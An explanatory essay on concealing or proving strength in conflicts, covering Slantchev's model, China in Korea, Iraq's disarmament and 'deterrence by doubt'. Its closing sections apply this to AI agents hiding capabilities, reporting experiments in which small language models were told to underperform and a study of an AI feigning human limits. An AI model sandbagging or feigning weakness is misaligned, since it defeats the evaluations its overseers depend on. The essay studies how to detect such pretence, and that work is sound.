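In the example above, A always accepts the low demand, so a strong B never gets to surprise it. That changes if the low demand is a bad enough deal for a strong B. Suppose a strong B beats an unprepared A 90% of the time and a prepared one 70% of the time, while a weak B wins 30% and 20% of the time. Each side loses 5 units by fighting, and A loses another 12 if it arms. The low demand is now 47, and a strong B would rather fight even a prepared A, for an expected 65. It makes the low demand only because A may refuse. In one equilibrium, A refuses half the time and fights unprepared, and a strong B then expects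 85 from the fight. Slantchev describes such a feint as luring the opponent into war.

These results depend on B having no easy, safe way to prove its strength. In Slantchev's game, a strong B can set itself apart only by making a demand that may start a fight. If it could prove its strength without loss or risk, it would do so in both examples, getting 75 in the first and 87 in the second. In each case, that is more than it expects even from a surprise attack.

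A strong B has less reason to prove its strength if A may be set on fighting whatever it learns. In a variant of the first example, A initially puts the chance that B is strong at only 20%. A won't arm if it hears nothing more, and an A that is willing to settle will accept a demand for 58. A strong B that proves its strength gets 75 if A is willing to settle and 40 if A is set on fighting. If B hides its strength, it gets 58 and 70 respectively. Hiding is better if the chance that A is set on fighting is above about 36%.

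Slantchev also argues that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis, because open debate makes it hard for their leaders to conceal whether they are willing to fight. A weak leader would get worse terms, and a strong one would have to run a greater risk of war to get good terms. The claim about strong leaders holds only if they still have to take a risk to be believed. If open debate proved that they were willing to fight, they would get better terms without that risk, and only weak leaders would be worse off.

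### China's hidden army in Korea

Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. By late September 1950 the North Korean army could no longer mount an organised defence, and the US government had to decide whether to send its forces across the 38th parallel and unify Korea. It first tried to work out whether China would intervene.

The signs suggested that China wasn't willing to fight. It hadn't sent significant numbers of troops into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It issued threats through state media and a diplomat whom the Americans distrusted, and at one point it said that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if American troops stayed south of it. By the usual reasoning about costly signals, if China had been willing to fight, it would have done something that a bluffer wouldn't risk.

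In late November the American command still estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. General MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November that he expected to end the war by Christmas. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea over mountain roads. They hid during the day, and if they had to march in daylight they stood still whenever an aircraft appeared, under threat of being shot by their own officers. The Chinese counterattack defeated the offensive.

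Thomas Schelling, a theorist of deterrence, found China's secrecy hard to explain, because an open entry in force might have persuaded the UN command to stop. Slantchev answers that UN aircraft could have destroyed the Chinese army on the road if they had found it. An open threat might have worked, but if the United States was determined to unify Korea, the threat would only have helped it prepare. The milder demand, that only American troops stay out, might have been enough. If it failed, China could still attack by surprise.

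The case fits the model well, but it doesn't prove that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. Slantchev calls his account stylised and thinks war may already have been unavoidable by November. He also rejects the rival accounts that China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, and that China wanted a fight.

He also uses the model to warn that when one side hides its strength, each side may ignore signals that would normally lead to a settlement. Suppose B has hidden its strength, and a confident A then takes a risky step to show how determined it is. B can't treat A's confidence as a sign that A is strong, because B created that confidence.

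### The honest agent's problem

Now suppose B really is weak and wants A to know it. A certain ability would let B do 100 units of damage to A, and A can prevent all of it with a defence that costs 10. If A thinks the probability that B has the ability is q, it buys the defence when 100q is more than 10, which means when q is more than 10%.

At q = 0.2, A buys the defence, although B probably poses no such threat. Even if B truthfully denies having the ability, A doesn't change its estimate, as in the earlier case where every type wants to seem weak. A's choice is reasonable because it would lose 20 on average without the defence.

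The honest B loses nothing if the defence only blocks attacks, as a wall does, but it suffers for an ability it never had if the defence is a limit on its computing power or a strike on its machines.

The more dangerous an ability is, the less B's denial of having it counts with A, even though being believed then matters more to B. If the ability would let B do 1,000 units of damage, A would choose the same defence whenever it thought the chance that B had the ability was above 1%.

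Failed tests can help show that B is incapable, but only if A trusts B to have tried. In the earlier example, half of all capable agents would fail on purpose, so A's estimate of the probability that B is capable could never fall below a third. Even unlimited testing could lower that estimate from 50% to 10% only if no more than one in nine capable agents were willing to fail deliberately.

A conclusive inspection would be worth up to 8 units to A at q = 0.2, because A could skip the defence in the 80% of cases where B is harmless. It is worth most, 9 units, when A's estimate is 10%, where buying the defence and going without it look equally good to A. B may also be able to surrender hardware or destroy a model in front of witnesses, but it has to keep the evidence, which Iraq did not do.

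### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and tied economic sanctions to its cooperation with inspectors. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, reports that Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons and equipment it hadn't declared. Iraq also destroyed the records that could have confirmed this, because it hoped the inspectors would find nothing to contradict its false declarations. When it later wanted to show that it had disarmed, it had no convincing proof.

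The inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents, according to *After Non-Detection, What?* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Each shell they destroyed proved that Iraq had owned at least that one, but without Iraq's full cooperation they could never be sure that they had found everything.

Iraq's own disclosures had the same weakness. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a central figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq then moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and tipped off the inspectors. The documents revealed biological weapons work that nobody had suspected, and analysts took them as evidence of how well Iraq could hide things. The CIA later judged the disclosure a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. In passages from its review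 that Time published, the agency admits that real moves towards openness seemed to confirm Iraq's deceptions.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the resulting trap for Iraq, in which both revealing more and continuing to deny made an end to sanctions unlikely. In terms of the defence example, a confession about the past raised other countries' estimate of what Iraq might still have, and Iraq had nothing it could show to lower it.

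In 1998 Saddam told his own advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

### Refusing inspection whether armed or not

Iraq may not have wanted everyone to believe it was weak. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a report that Saddam rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Writers on the war call this "deterrence by doubt".

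In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power, B, may try to acquire advanced weapons, and a big power, A, decides whether to attack. A may be a dove, which doesn't want to attack; a hawk, which does; or an opportunist, which attacks if it knows B is unarmed but is normally deterred if B is armed. There is also a small chance that B is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspections never make mistakes and cost almost nothing.

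One might expect an armed B to invite inspectors, since proof of its weapons would deter the opportunists. Silence would then reveal that B was unarmed. But there is an equilibrium in which B always refuses:

- An unarmed B refuses because opportunists would attack if they knew.
- An armed B refuses because A would take the revelation as a sign that B is crazy, and would be more likely to attack. A's suspicion makes sense, because a crazy B values keeping its weapons in peacetime more than a normal B does, and so gains more from deterring an attack.

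In a second equilibrium, with full disclosure, B always tries to get weapons, because everyone would know if it had none. Doubt gives an unarmed B some protection without the expense of weapons. If weapons are costly enough to develop, every type of A is better off with the doubt, because B is less likely to arm. If they are cheaper, some opportunists would rather know whether B is armed.

A may then be able to say which it prefers. In a third equilibrium, which exists only for some costs and some mixes of types, certain opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves send a conciliatory message. After a demand, B always tries to arm because it expects A to find out whether the attempt succeeded. The demand therefore gets A its information but also raises the risk that B has weapons.

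The model explains how a weak agent could refuse a perfect inspection, but it may not explain Iraq. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in the Iraqi records for deterrence by doubt. In the recordings, Saddam and his advisers worry that new admissions would bring more punishment, and conclude that sanctions would stay whatever they did. Some inspections also reached into Saddam's personal security apparatus, so allowing them meant exposing more than weapons programmes.

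American policy gave the Iraqis grounds for this pessimism. In 1997 the US secretary of state said she didn't agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in March 2003 President Bush said privately that US forces would go in even if Saddam left. Scholars still disagree about the motive for the war. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Washington mainly wanted to stop a suspected nuclear programme. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) describes one school of historians who agree that weapons and terrorism were the main concern, and another who think the aim was to preserve American dominance.

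If the second school is right, even perfect proof might not have prevented the invasion. Iraq is good evidence that true statements and partial disclosures can fail to convince, but much weaker evidence that conclusive proof would have brought peace. Proof can bring peace only if the other side also makes a binding promise to treat an agent better once it has proved its weakness.

### What can expose pretence

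A pretender sometimes reveals itself by scoring worse than chance. Someone who guesses on 100 true-or-false questions will get about 50 right, and will get 35 or fewer less than once in 500 tries. A person who scores 35 therefore probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists use this reasoning to identify patients who exaggerate an impairment. Cacioli notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) that such scores are rare even among people who are faking, so although a very low score is strong evidence of pretence, an ordinary low score does not show whether someone is pretending.

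Cacioli tested the idea on three small language models, using questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%. When he told the models to underperform, none of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, scored lower, but largely by favouring the fifth and sixth options, whichever answer was right. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where the fifth option was correct. When Cacioli instead asked the models to choose the least likely answer, the two that had mostly ignored the first instruction scored well below chance, as low as 2.4%. They could recognise right answers and avoid them, but didn't take "underperform" as an instruction to do so.

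These were small models following an open instruction, so the result is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do on its own initiative. Cacioli suggests checking whether the options a model favours have changed, a test that would have caught Llama-3-8B. Deliberate underperformance can escape detection, and he describes finding it as an open problem.

A pretender can also give itself away by doing too well. In *Capability Inversion*, Gans (2025) studies tests meant to tell an AI from a human. To pass for human, the AI has to hold back on tasks where humans fail, so it has to know which tasks those are. If it greatly overestimates human ability in even one area, it will do suspiciously well there, and Gans shows that it then can't reliably pass the best possible test. He expects some of these misjudgements to persist, partly because it is hard to learn about failure from examples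 of success.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives an example. When people recalled a string of digits wrongly, their answer had the right length only 55% of the time. Models simulating human memory got the length right in 87% of their wrong answers. They often repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do.

The same approach could expose a strong AI agent that imitates a weaker one, provided A knows better than B how weaker systems fail. This condition is hard to meet, because B may have built such systems itself.

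Even a test that misses some pretenders can help an honest B. Suppose a test catches 60% of the agents that feign weakness and never flags an honest one. If A starts with a 20% estimate that B has the dangerous ability, a clean result lowers it to 9%, and A no longer buys the defence. If A starts at 50%, the estimate falls only to 29%, and A still buys the defence. An honest B should be glad to take the test, and a strong B has to take it too, because refusing would reveal its strength.
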